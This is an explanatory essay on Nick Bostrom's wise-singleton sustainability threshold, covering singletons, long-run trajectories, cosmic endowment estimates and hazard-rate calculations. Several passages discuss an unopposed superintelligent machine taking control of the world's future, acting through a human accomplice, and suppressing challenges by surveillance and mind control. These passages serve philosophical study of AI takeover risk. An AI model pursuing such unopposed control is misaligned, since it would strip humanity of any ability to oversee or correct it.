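# The Wise-Singleton Sustainability Threshold: What a Single World Controller Would Need to Sustain a Good Future

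## Singletons, long-run trajectories and the loss of value

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the wise-singleton sustainability threshold, a concept from the study of humanity's long-term future, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It is the minimum level of capability that a patient, risk-conscious and unopposed agent in charge of the world would need to go on to settle and reshape much of the reachable universe. Bostrom thought present-day humanity was already above that level and lacked unity and wisdom more than power. The concept depends on two others: the singleton, which is the kind of agent described, and the long-run trajectory, which such an agent would secure or ruin.

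### What counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could, among other things, prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

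A singleton must have the power to rule out rivals, so a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation lay within reach. The universe could still hold many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another. The United Nations is far from being a singleton, since it has no power to tax and cannot disarm its strongest members.

The definition is otherwise very loose. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligence (an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field) so powerful that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also allowed for singletons with no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures came to accept the same basic values, those values and the people who held them would together make up an "agency" in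 his broad sense.

His other example without a ruler is a moral code that enforces itself. Suppose the code tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people accept it and can monitor compliance well enough, outsiders do better by joining, whatever they think of its content, and eventually everyone may adopt it. The result is a singleton only if the code prescribes enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society. A universal rule against theft presumably would not be enough.

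A singleton could also contain an enormous variety of independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does, and those inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what the singleton does. A machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as security and leaving the rest alone. It might even deliberately increase the diversity within its borders. Bostrom warned against assuming that every singleton would have the habits of a large human bureaucracy, such as rigidity and micromanagement.

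Bostrom's concept of a singleton covers both a dictator and a moral code. He argued that the concept is useful because all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, and a species with this ability may develop very differently from one without it. He also wrote that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

### Whether one will form

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom called it an open question but considered it "more likely true than not".

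He gave several reasons for this. People have organised themselves at ever higher levels, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and today's international bodies, and extrapolating this trend leads to a single authority. Surveillance (with reliable lie detection), mind control, better communications and artificial intelligence would make one easier to set up. An agency with a decisive lead in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, could use that lead to keep everyone else from catching up. Support for a single authority might also grow slowly as global problems became more pressing, perhaps after a disaster, just as the League of Nations and the United Nations both came out of world wars.

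However, wider use of cryptography could make centrally controlled singletons harder to establish, and if a singleton's drawbacks and risks outweigh its benefits, people who recognize this may resist and make one less likely to form. The historical trend also seems to be weaker evidence than it first appears, because it includes many mergers of smaller units into larger ones but no case of several great powers giving way to one authority that none of them can defy. The argument from a technological lead is probably stronger, since it requires only that some agency get far enough ahead once. The hypothesis also sets no date, so someone who accepts it can still expect thousands of years of rival states.

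Once formed, a singleton might remain stable forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies allowed it to prevent every internal challenge. Most governments in history have ended, and the people who came after could try something else. People under a singleton might never get that chance, so any judgement of it has to consider the whole future it would govern.

### Sorting futures by their long-run course

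Trajectory analysis compares futures on that scale. The analyst sets aside the next election, war or invention and asks what course civilisation takes over its whole remaining life. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2007) listed questions that still apply at this level of abstraction: whether and when Earth-originating life goes extinct, whether it colonises the galaxy, whether machine intelligence surpasses biological intelligence, and whether the quality of life radically improves or deteriorates. He answered the objection that nobody can foresee such things by arguing that predictability does not always fall with distance in time. For example, it may be hard to predict where a traveller will be one hour after setting out but easy to predict that she will have arrived after five.

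He sorted the possible courses into four families. Extinction here means that humanity dies out and leaves no successors.

Recurrent collapse means that civilisation falls, recovers and falls again, indefinitely. It needs an oddly well-tuned cause, one severe enough to bring down every advanced civilisation that arises but never severe enough to kill the species. The pattern is also unlikely to last. If each cycle carries some chance of a final exit, either into extinction or upwards into a different condition, the pattern ends with probability one unless that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough. With a 1 per cent chance of exit per cycle (an illustrative figure, not Bostrom's), the probability that the pattern lasts 500 cycles is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent.

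On a plateau, technology levels off near the present state or moderately above it and stays there. Bostrom argued that the laws of physics do not seem to forbid further development, and that sheer difficulty would only delay it, as long as the work divides into feasible steps. Humanity might decide to stop, but the decision would have to bind every country and every underground laboratory for tens of thousands of years. He thought a plateau could endure better than a cycle of collapses if a very stable political system, with greatly increased powers of surveillance and population control, chose to preserve its status quo. Such a system would be a singleton or very close to one.

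The remaining family is posthumanity, a condition radically unlike the present human one. Either a population above a trillion or a life expectancy of more than 500 years would qualify, and human biology need not change. What Bostrom called the Technological Completion Conjecture underlies this family. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture could be false, since some capabilities may stay out of reach however long people work on them. But if something like it holds, the two middle families look more peculiar the longer the period considered, while the cumulative probabilities of extinction and of reaching posthumanity can only rise.

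*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four kinds of trajectory. In status quo trajectories, civilisation stays broadly as it is. In catastrophe trajectories, one or more events do it significant harm. In technological transformation trajectories, radical breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course. In astronomical trajectories, it expands beyond its home planet into the accessible cosmos. These classes overlap. A breakthrough in AI could lead to catastrophe or expansion, and a catastrophe trajectory may include a full recovery.

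Baum and colleagues largely agreed with Bostrom about the status quo. The warming Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years, and past major extinctions suggest that a civilisation like today's would be unlikely to last even that long. They conceded that they might be underestimating its durability, but thought it at least as easy to overestimate it, since everyone who makes the estimate lives within the status quo.

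Neither scheme ranks futures by how good they are. For that an analyst must decide what to plot, and ethical theories disagree about it: some count the total quality of life across a population, others the average, others the condition of the worst off. Baum and colleagues left the vertical axes of their graphs unlabelled partly for this reason. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a general form that leaves the choice open. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, plots the value of humanity at each instant against time and treats the value of the future as the area under the curve. With v(t) for the value at time t and T for the end of the story, that is

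V = ∫₀ᵀ v(t) dt.

Changing the trajectory is then worth the area between the old and new curves. The curve can also fall below zero. A population cannot be negative, as Baum and colleagues pointed out, but experience can be, when a person would rather be unconscious than have it. If such experience dominates, a longer future is worse than a shorter one.

### Catastrophe without extinction

Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* uses the term "existential catastrophe" for any disaster that annihilates Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential for desirable development. Extinction permanently reduces human value to zero, but the second kind of catastrophe can happen even while many people remain alive.

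In a later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom sorted these catastrophes by their relation to technological maturity, meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that is feasible. He named four classes:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
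- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that allows only a small part of the possible value, and that nobody can afterwards put right.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments permanently destroy them.

A permanent plateau below maturity and an endless cycle of collapse both count as stagnation. Posthumanity does not fit into a single category, because it includes the best futures as well as flawed and ruined ones. These posthuman futures could all look the same on a graph of technology over time.

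A world controller could bring about any class except extinction without killing anyone. For example, a regime could forbid spaceflight and most new technology but keep its people fed and content for as long as the Earth can support them. To use an illustrative figure, if a good civilisation spread across the galaxy would have held a million times as much value over the same period, the regime would lose 99.9999 per cent of the possible value, even if nobody living under it were unhappy. The size of that loss depends on value growing with the number of good lives. If only the average quality of life counts, the regime may have lost nothing.

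Other cases depend less on that assumption. In one example of flawed realisation, a controller could reach maturity, settle many star systems and fill them with activity that no one experiences, or with lives of misery. Misery would make the value negative. In an example of subsequent ruination, a controller could govern well for ten thousand years and then come to pursue worse aims with all its powers intact.

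The scheme implies, uncomfortably, that a war killing most of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild, whereas the contented regime might be one. Bostrom called the collapse of civilisation potentially recoverable from the perspective of humanity as a whole, but added that in our moral attitudes we should perhaps regard both sorts of disaster as unimaginably bad. The distinction still matters for judging a controller, because a low death toll is no evidence that the controller has kept humanity's future options open.

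### Capability, aims and persistence

Any proposed controller raises three separate questions. Is it capable enough to survive the dangers ahead, develop the technology it needs and expand? Are its aims good enough to be worth fulfilling? Will it stay that way for as long as it rules?

A world government with good aims but little capability might let humanity die out or stagnate. A highly capable one with poor aims would tend towards a flawed realisation. One that began with both capability and good aims could still end in ruination if its aims decayed. Bostrom thought a singleton could be perpetually stable, but stability alone would not prevent this, because an institution can keep power forever while its aims change.

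People who argue about AI today worry mostly about its aims. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on single and multiple powerful AI systems, sets out the reasoning behind a race to build a singleton. On this reasoning, there will be only one singleton, so its makers get one attempt at alignment, which means making it pursue the goals they intend. If the winning team fails, it does not help that the second-place team would have succeeded.

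Bostrom's threshold concerns only capability. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter of his book, defines "wise" as patient and savvy about existential risks, and a singleton as internally coordinated and without opponents. An agent with all of these qualities could still want to turn every galaxy it reached into something worthless, and it would meet the threshold as easily as a benevolent one. The threshold also assumes that the controller is wise, so meeting it is no evidence that the controller would still be wise a million years later.

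## A wise world government with today's technology

Bostrom (2014) discusses the threshold in *Superintelligence*, where he asks what a superintelligent machine could do to the world. An agent's power over the future, he wrote, depends partly on its own abilities and resources and partly on how these compare with those of other agents whose goals conflict with its own. Without such rivals, only its own abilities matter. Above a certain minimum, the wise-singleton sustainability threshold, starting with more abilities matters little, because the agent can plan how to gain any it lacks.

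### What the definition requires

Bostrom defines a set of capabilities as exceeding the threshold if and only if a patient system that is alert to existential risk could use them to colonise and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe, as long as it faced no intelligent opposition or competition.

The capabilities are what the system starts with, such as its intellect, its technology, the size of its population and how widely that population has spread. The threshold applies to these capabilities, not to whoever holds them, so we can ask whether humanity has passed it even though humanity is neither united nor especially patient. Bostrom explains in an endnote that the hypothetical test is whether a wise and unopposed singleton with these capabilities could eventually have settled and rebuilt much of the universe.

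To count as wise, the system must give substantial and "well-directed" concern to the very long-term consequences of its actions. "Well-directed" probably means that the concern covers the dangers that matter, rather than that the system has good aims, because Bostrom used the threshold to measure the powers of any unopposed system, whatever it wanted.

The definition also assumes that the government has no opponents. Under Bostrom's 2005 definition, a singleton can prevent challenges to its supremacy. For this threshold, he required only a political structure with enough internal coordination and no external opponents. The threshold therefore does not show how strong a government would have to be to defeat rival states or survive a coup.

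The accessible universe is the part that travellers from Earth could in theory reach before the expansion of space carries it away. Bostrom did not specify how much of it counts as a "large part".

### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom acknowledged that colonising other galaxies is far beyond present technology. But the threshold concerns an agent's indirect reach, which he distinguished from its direct reach. Direct reach is what the agent can do with its current abilities, and indirect reach is what it could do after using those abilities to acquire others.

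He introduced the distinction earlier in the book to compare three kinds of superintelligence: a mind much faster than a human one, a large collective of lesser minds, and a mind of higher quality than any human's. Their direct reaches differ, since a better mind might solve some problems that a collective of any size never could. But any of the three could in time develop the technology to create the other two, so their indirect reach is equal. Present-day human intelligence has the same indirect reach, assuming people can eventually create some form of superintelligence.

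Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine that controlled a nanotechnology assembler. With no intelligent opposition, it could overcome any natural obstacle to its survival, develop the other technologies it needed and launch a single von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that copies itself using material from asteroids, planets and stars. Error-correcting code would keep the copies faithful to the original. They would spread at a significant fraction of the speed of light and use whatever they reached as the machine preferred.

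A world government with today's technology would have to follow the same route from a much earlier starting point. Indirect reach doesn't depend on how long this takes, so two agents can have equal indirect reach even if one needs a decade and the other a hundred thousand years. The difference matters only if something could stop the slower agent before it gets there.

### Extinction or astronomical capability

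Bostrom illustrated the threshold with a graph of a wise singleton's capability over time, crossed by three horizontal lines. The lowest marks short-term viability. A species below it, for example because its population is too small, tends to die out quickly. The middle line is the sustainability threshold. Between these two lines, luck determines whether the singleton goes extinct or gains enough people, territory or technology to cross the middle line. Above that line, it will "almost certainly" keep gaining until it nears the top line, the cosmic endowment, which is everything it could ever use. The graph therefore has two attractors, or end states that trajectories lead to, which are extinction and astronomical capability.

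Bostrom thought that the gap between short-term viability and sustainability, where a singleton's fate depends on luck, may be rather small. An endnote gives a natural scale for measuring it, the logarithm of the population that a given level of capability could sustain at subsistence if all resources went to that end. Bostrom gave no figures for either threshold, but invented ones can illustrate the scale. If short-term viability required the capability to sustain 1,000 people and sustainability required 100,000, the gap would be a factor of 100, or two powers of ten. A civilisation with a billion people at each of 6 × 10^17 stars would be almost 22 powers of ten above the sustainability threshold. A singleton would then stop depending on luck with most of its growth on this scale still ahead.

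Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) has a similar graph for humanity as it is, with extinction at the bottom and technological maturity at the top. The graph illustrates his older argument that humanity is unlikely to stay between the two for ever, and it allows for an exit in either direction. The 2014 claim is much stronger because it assumes wisdom and unity. Under that assumption, a civilisation not far above bare viability would almost certainly exit upwards.

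A singleton above the threshold is by definition *able* to colonise much of the universe. The graph goes further and shows it almost certainly gaining the capability to do so, but it might prefer to stop. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial* (2018) reports the view of Frank and colleagues that sustainability may itself be an attractor for civilisations. Heat could be one reason to level off, because at around 10^16 watts humanity's power use would begin to directly affect the Earth's energy balance. A member of the reading group that discussed *Superintelligence 8* also doubted that there are only two outcomes, and thought an AI that aimed at sustainability would be far safer than one that strove for the cosmic endowment. Another member replied that lasting self-sufficiency is probably impossible under known physics, since computation uses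 up free energy and the local supply is limited.

Bostrom answered this in the next chapter of his book with what he called the instrumental convergence thesis. Better technology and more resources help with a wide range of final goals, so intelligent agents with very different goals are likely to seek them. A steady state on Earth would in any case end when the planet became uninhabitable, perhaps a billion years from now. Bostrom's answer covers most singletons, but not one whose goal is to leave the rest of the universe alone.

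### The case for going slowly

Limited forms of superintelligence pass the threshold if they have some way to act on the world. If that world has people, a screen for communicating with a human accomplice would be enough. Bostrom put the threshold even lower, arguing that a wise singleton with only the technology and intellect of contemporary humanity should easily be able to find a reliable path to astronomical capability.

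The argument is that natural events such as asteroid impacts pose little existential risk over the time a careful civilisation would need, and safe measures could reduce that risk further. Most existential risk comes from human activity, especially from technologies that nobody has yet developed. Rival states find it hard to forgo such technologies because each fears that another will get them first. A singleton has no rivals, so it can delay each technology until it understands the risks.

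It would use the time for safer improvements. Bostrom suggested that it perfect its education system, information technology and collective decision-making, and use these to review its options very thoroughly. It would turn to synthetic biology, human enhancement medicine, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence only after this review. Each safe improvement would help it make the more dangerous decisions later.

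This plan depends on a cleaner division between safe and dangerous capabilities than actually exists. Bostrom put information technology among the seemingly less hazardous capabilities and machine intelligence among those to delay, but progress in information technology contributes to progress in machine intelligence. According to another endnote in the same book, neural networks at first required too much computing power to work well, and came back into use once fast graphics processors made them practical to run. A singleton that improved its computers while postponing machine intelligence would have to monitor how people used the computers.

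Delay would also have to be cheap, and on a cosmic scale it seems to be. Bostrom estimated in 2013 that a civilisation would need billions of years to reach even 1 per cent of the resources it could ever obtain, and he called a delay of several million years "brief" in this context. To illustrate, a typical star shines steadily for about 10^18 seconds, so waiting a million years wastes about 0.003 per cent of its light. If the wait lowered the risk of losing everything by one percentage point, the gain would be about 300 times the loss. (This ignores the galaxies that slip out of reach in the meantime.)

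However, the people alive at the start would lose much more under a patient world government, because they might die of conditions that a faster one could have cured. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Considering only the interests of existing people, he found that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting, and that for many settings of his models the best strategy is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. According to the paper's online version, he had planned to analyse timing from an impersonal standpoint too, but set this aside. The 2014 argument takes that impersonal standpoint by making the singleton patient, so the paper does not contradict it.

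Delaying space colonisation can be dangerous as well as wasteful. Ćirković (2004), in *Forecast for the Next Eon*, estimated what humanity would lose by colonising space late and considered his figure too low, partly because civilisations that do not colonise are more exposed to existential risks of every kind. Bostrom agreed that self-sustaining colonies offer protection, since no disaster on a single planet could then kill everyone. A singleton that stays on Earth for a long time gives up this protection, so it can wait safely only if it keeps the risk on Earth very low throughout.

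### Stone Age humans

Bostrom thought one could argue that *Homo sapiens* passed the threshold soon after it evolved. Twenty thousand years ago people had stone axes, bone tools, spear-throwers and fire, which may already have given the species an excellent chance of surviving to the present era. In a note, he added that a wise singleton that understood evolution could in principle have slowly raised its collective intelligence through a eugenics programme. He conceded that there was "something queer" about saying Stone Age people had enough technology to pass the threshold, because no singleton could realistically have formed then, let alone a patient one that understood existential risk.

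The example may be odder than Bostrom allowed. To coordinate bands scattered across several continents, a Stone Age singleton would have needed ways to send messages and keep records. These are technologies, so they presumably belong in the capability set. If the word "singleton" simply assumes unity, the thought experiment gives Stone Age people an ability they did not have, and the threshold for a singleton that must maintain its own unity is higher than Bostrom's example suggests. The claim about contemporary humanity does not have this problem, because worldwide communication already exists.

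The species survived, but that is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to ask if it had died out. The reading group for *Superintelligence 8* also disagreed about how capable early humans were. One member thought they were closer to chimpanzees than to modern people with modern technology. Another pointed out that they had spread all over the planet, which chimpanzees never did. The second point seems more relevant, because the threshold depends on what people could go on to achieve rather than what they could do at the time.

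### How much lies within reach

Bostrom estimated that probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10^18 stars before cosmic expansion put the rest out of reach. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, they could reach about 2 × 10^20. A small fraction of the solar system's resources would supply the energy. The number of lives these stars could support depends heavily on how people would live.

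| Where people live | Number of human lives |
|---|---|
| On Earth only, a billion at a time for a billion years | 10^16 |
| On habitable planets, assuming one star in ten has one | 10^35 |
| In large rotating space habitats | 10^43 |
| As emulations on computers powered by stars | 10^58 |

An emulation is a working copy of a human brain in software. To estimate how many emulated lives are possible, Bostrom supposed that a technologically mature civilisation would surround each reachable star with solar collectors and capture some 10^26 watts. Computers close to the physical limit of energy efficiency could use that power to perform 10^47 operations per second per star, or about 10^67 across all reachable stars. A typical star shines for 10^18 seconds, which gives 10^85 operations in total. If an emulation needs 10^18 operations per second, a hundred-year life takes about 10^27 operations,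 so there could be 10^58 such lives, which Bostrom described as a lower bound.

The total of 10^67 operations per second matches the larger star count, so the estimate of 10^58 lives seems to require probes travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, the same calculation gives about 2 × 10^56 lives. Bostrom's 2013 paper estimated 10^52 emulated lives, mainly because it assumed far less computing power per star. The estimate changed by a factor of a million within a year, so it is very uncertain, and emulations might not be conscious. But even the estimate for habitable planets is 10^19 times what the Earth could support alone, which is enough to make the choice of controller extremely important.

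### Technology, coordination and insight

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* already contained much of the reasoning behind the threshold. Bostrom represented humanity's situation as a position in a space whose three axes are technology, coordination and insight. A civilisation far along all three would be safe. Humanity is some way from that region, and the shortest path there may not be the best one because dangerous regions lie in between.

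More technology can make things worse if it comes too early. Suppose someone discovers an immensely destructive weapon that is easy to make and has no effective defence against it. A civilisation that cannot keep the weapon out of people's hands cannot last, because in a large enough population somebody will use it. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn and called such a discovery a black ball. The atomic bomb could have been one if the fissile material it requires were not rare and expensive to make.

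On this diagram, the threshold is the level of technology a civilisation needs to start with if its coordination and insight are already high. Bostrom's answer is less surprising given that the definition assumes two of the three coordinates are high. The diagram has no axis for values, although his paper lists them among four things to aim for: better judgement, better coordination, more technology and resources, and values that do not become corrupted along the way.

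The paper also explains why "sustainability" has an unusual meaning here. A rocket is in a fairly sustainable state on its launch pad or drifting in space, but not in mid-air. If it cut its fuel use until it could only just hover, it would stay where it was for longer and then crash. It does better to burn fuel faster for a while to escape the Earth's gravity. Bostrom thought that humanity is likewise in transition and needs a sustainable trajectory rather than a sustainable state.

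This seems to support haste, whereas the argument about the wise singleton supports delay. The two are compatible if fuel stands for existential risk. A divided world incurs some of that risk every year, through the chance of a great war or a black ball. A singleton that had paused dangerous research would incur much less, so it could hover for a very long time before it had to climb.

Bostrom added that the problem of minimising existential risk "has no known solution", unlike that of a rocket's fuel consumption. A year later he wrote that a wise singleton could readily plot a reliable course. Both claims can be true only if the singleton would find the solution in the time it gained, or if being wise includes already knowing it.

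### What the word "wise" takes for granted

According to Bostrom, humanity differs from this scenario "merely" in not being a singleton and not being wise. The quotation marks are his, and both gaps are very large. To go slowly in the right way, a government must recognise dangerous technologies before anyone has built them, and keep them from everyone, including its own officials, for centuries. If a world government failed at any of this, Bostrom could reply that it had not been wise enough, so its failure would not refute the claim that the threshold is low. The threshold is low partly because it is defined for a singleton that is already wise, and most of the difficulty lies in being wise.

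His best defence is that the singleton need not know much at the start. It needs enough caution to invest in better education and better decisions, which would make it wiser. This is a good reply about insight, because a government aware of its ignorance can wait and study, but a weaker one about patience, because an impatient ruler would not make those investments. Mortal rulers have a reason to be impatient. The essay *a simple model of agi deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more. This would apply to a dictator hoping for a cure for old age.

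A government that is nearly wise may not do nearly as well as a wise one. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that few institutions can consistently act as rationally as existential risk demands, and that attempts to imitate such rationality in less perfect institutions can easily backfire. Governments may use talk of risk to justify aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies or restrictions on civil liberties, which could increase existential risk. An online essay, *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, similarly argues that his later proposal to empower a global government would increase existential risk overall. The 2014 graph shows only wise singletons, so it gives no reason to think that a slightly unwise one would follow a similar trajectory.

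Bostrom plotted capacity rather than value, so a benevolent singleton and one with worthless aims would follow the same curve. He understood that power and goodness are separate. He closed his estimate of the endowment by picturing the happiness of each life as a teardrop of joy and urging readers to make sure the tears really would be joyful, and in his next chapter he argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The name he chose may still mislead, since people usually call something sustainable when they think it worth sustaining. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) disagrees with him on a further question, how far futures differ in value even without an existential catastrophe.

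People rarely seem to discuss the threshold by name. The reading group's guide restated the definition and also described the threshold as apparently low. Members who discussed related points disputed the two attractors, the size of the endowment, and the abilities of early humans.

### Aliens and simulators

In an endnote to the claim that natural risks are small, Bostrom also assumed that no extraterrestrial civilisation will get in the way and that the simulation hypothesis (that our world is a computer simulation) is false. If either assumption is wrong, he wrote, there may be important risks from non-human intelligent beings.

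The definition stipulates that there is no intelligent opposition, so it would still hold if such opposition existed, but being above the threshold would be worth less. A government that spent a million years preparing, expecting to lose little by waiting, might find that another civilisation had spent that time expanding and had taken much of the endowment. If the world is a simulation, whoever runs it could end it, and it is hard to see how patience or better technology would help.

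In the reading group, one member objected that if the estimates of the endowment were right, older civilisations would have settled the galaxy and people would have noticed their probes. Another answered that some species has to be first. Work by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord gives this answer more formal support. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) summarises their finding that the biology is so uncertain that humanity may well be alone, or nearly alone, in the observable universe. Bostrom's assumption about aliens is therefore reasonable, though far from certain. Astronomy offers no comparable support for his assumption about simulators, and elsewhere in the book he suggested that a superintelligent agent may assign a significant probability to living in a simulation.

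### Delay and stagnation

A government that can postpone dangerous technologies can also ban them permanently, and humanity would then stagnate. Bostrom noted in 2013 that coordination strong enough to monitor everyone continually, or to censor hazardous information indefinitely, would create very significant existential risks without adequate safeguards. Yet a singleton would probably need nearly that much control to carry out Bostrom's plan, because a single undeclared laboratory could make the delay pointless.

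*Superintelligence* lists several reasons why a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped, including doubt about its own stability. A world government might hold back technologies that would make rebellion easier, even if they had good uses, or avoid developing new weapons of mass destruction in case it later broke up. A government that takes existential risk seriously would have these worries, so caution alone could keep a useful technology out of reach for as long as the government felt insecure, possibly forever.

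In a divided world, those who want to move ahead can do so without everyone's agreement. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) makes this point against theories that explain the absence of visible aliens by the need for sustainable growth. Such theories unrealistically treat a whole galactic civilisation as a single unit. Early human tribes spread across the most habitable land within walking distance whether or not any particular tribe lived sustainably. A singleton would make the assumption true, and one decision to stay at home could bind everyone.

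Bostrom could reply that a wise singleton would recognise permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, and that going slowly is different from stopping. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) support the second point in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, where they argued that a successful transition to sustainable development would help humanity avoid collapse and leave it free to colonise the galaxy later. They thought it premature to conclude that the transition is necessary, since the limits to exponential growth may lie beyond the planet. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, slow and inconspicuous expansion may even be the rational form of sustainable expansion. The paper proposes a different threshold, at which AI-run industry in space makes some kind of expansion rational even when rapid settlement by living people is not. Humanity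 has not yet reached this threshold, although Bostrom thought humanity passed his long ago. A patient government could therefore be able to reach the stars eventually and still have no good reason to set out for a long time.

This reply is sound for a singleton that really is wise, but it wouldn't much help people living under an actual world government tell whether theirs was wise. A government that was waiting until it understood nanotechnology and one that never meant to allow it would both ban the research, inspect the laboratories and promise a review. Bostrom's plan includes a review but sets no date for it and gives nobody outside the government the power to insist on one.

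## How low the failure rate must be

A government that holds back dangerous technologies for thousands of years must itself stay sound throughout. Its chance of doing so depends on its hazard rate, the chance that it fails in a given year if it has not failed already. A disaster could destroy it, rivals could overthrow it, or it could keep its power while its aims go bad. Bostrom's threshold leaves out most of this risk.

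### A risk that never changes

Let h be the yearly hazard, and suppose that it stays the same. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, the chance of getting through two is (1 − h)², and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − h)^T. For small h this is very nearly

S(T) = e^(−hT),

where e is about 2.718. A government with a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year looks safe, since it has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through any particular year. But it has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, and a chance below 0.01 per cent of lasting 10,000. The table gives the same calculation for other hazards.

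| Yearly hazard | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years | Lasts 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 90% |

Solving the formula for h gives h = −ln(S)/T. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, the hazard must therefore be about one in ten million a year. Hazards from separate causes add up, so this limit applies to all causes combined. If disaster, overthrow and corrupted aims each had a chance of one in ten million a year, the chance of avoiding all three for a million years would be 74 per cent.

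How long the government must last depends on its task. If it only had to keep the peace for 1,000 years while people studied the dangerous technologies, an annual failure risk of one in 10,000 would give it a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long. If it had to oversee the settlement of the galaxy, it would need to last much longer, because a probe travelling at half the speed of light takes about 200,000 years to cross the galaxy.

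Uncertainty about the hazard makes very long survival more likely than the average hazard suggests. *Extinction risk and longtermism* gives the example of human extinction, for which the economist Nicholas Stern used a rate of 0.1 per cent a year. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought this at least ten times too high. Someone who finds both views equally credible should settle on a rate much closer to Ng's. If Ng's rate is taken as 0.01 per cent, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 37 per cent at his rate and almost nothing at Stern's. The average is about 18 per cent, which is what a constant hazard of 0.017 per cent a year would give. Over long periods, nearly all the chance of survival comes from the possibility that the hazard is very low.

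### A risk that falls

With a constant hazard above zero, failure is certain sooner or later. A government has some chance of lasting for ever only if its hazard falls, and falls fast enough. Write h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on for its hazards in successive centuries. The chance of surviving them all is the product

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…

As long as no single hazard is 100 per cent, this product is above zero if and only if the hazards add up to a finite number.

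The proof has two parts. Since 1 − h is at most e^(−h), the product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazards. If that sum grows without limit, the product shrinks to zero. Conversely, if the sum is finite, then after enough centuries the hazards still to come add up to less than 1. The chance of failing at some point is at most the sum of the separate chances, so there is some chance of surviving them all.

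Suppose the hazard is 10 per cent in the first century and halves in each century after that. The hazards add up to 20 per cent, so the chance of lasting for ever is at least 80 per cent. Multiplying the chances of surviving each century gives about 81 per cent. Half of the total risk falls in the first century, and hardly any remains after ten centuries.

Now suppose instead that the hazard is 10 per cent in the first century, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on. The hazard still falls towards zero, but the sum of the hazards grows without limit, so the government is bound to fail eventually. Even so, it has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years and a 19 per cent chance of lasting a billion. No government needs to last for ever, since the stars will not shine for ever. The chance of surviving any finite period depends on the total hazard within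 it.

Ord calls the condition to aim for "existential security". *what is existential security* quotes his description of it as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". According to the same page, the yearly risk must either trend downwards indefinitely or be extremely low and roughly stable. A downward trend does not always make permanent survival possible, as the example of the slowly falling hazard shows, and a stable risk never does. In either case, though, a civilization could survive long enough to settle a galaxy.

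*Existential security* divides the task into reducing the most pressing risks and then virtually eliminating all future ones. A world government might manage the first but not the second. If it cut the risk from 10 per cent a century to 1 per cent and could get it no lower, humanity would probably survive for something like a hundred centuries, which is far too short for Bostrom's purposes. Even if a singleton removed every other danger, it could still go wrong itself. If nobody could then correct it, humanity's existential risk could never be lower than the risk of such a failure.

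### Waiting and changing

Whether patience helps depends on the kind of risk a government faces. *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with distinguishing two kinds. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. The risk of an asteroid impact is an example. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition and generally does not depend on how long the move takes. The development of advanced AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

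If a government must pass through k dangerous steps, with chances of disaster s₁ to s_k, and also bears a constant state risk h for T years, its chance of coming through is

(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − s_k) × e^(−hT).

If five inventions each carry a 2 per cent chance of disaster, for instance, the step risks alone reduce the chance of success to about 90 per cent. Waiting does not improve this unless people use the time to make the steps safer. Bostrom's case for going slowly therefore depends on a delay of T years lowering the step risks by more than the roughly hT of state risk it adds.

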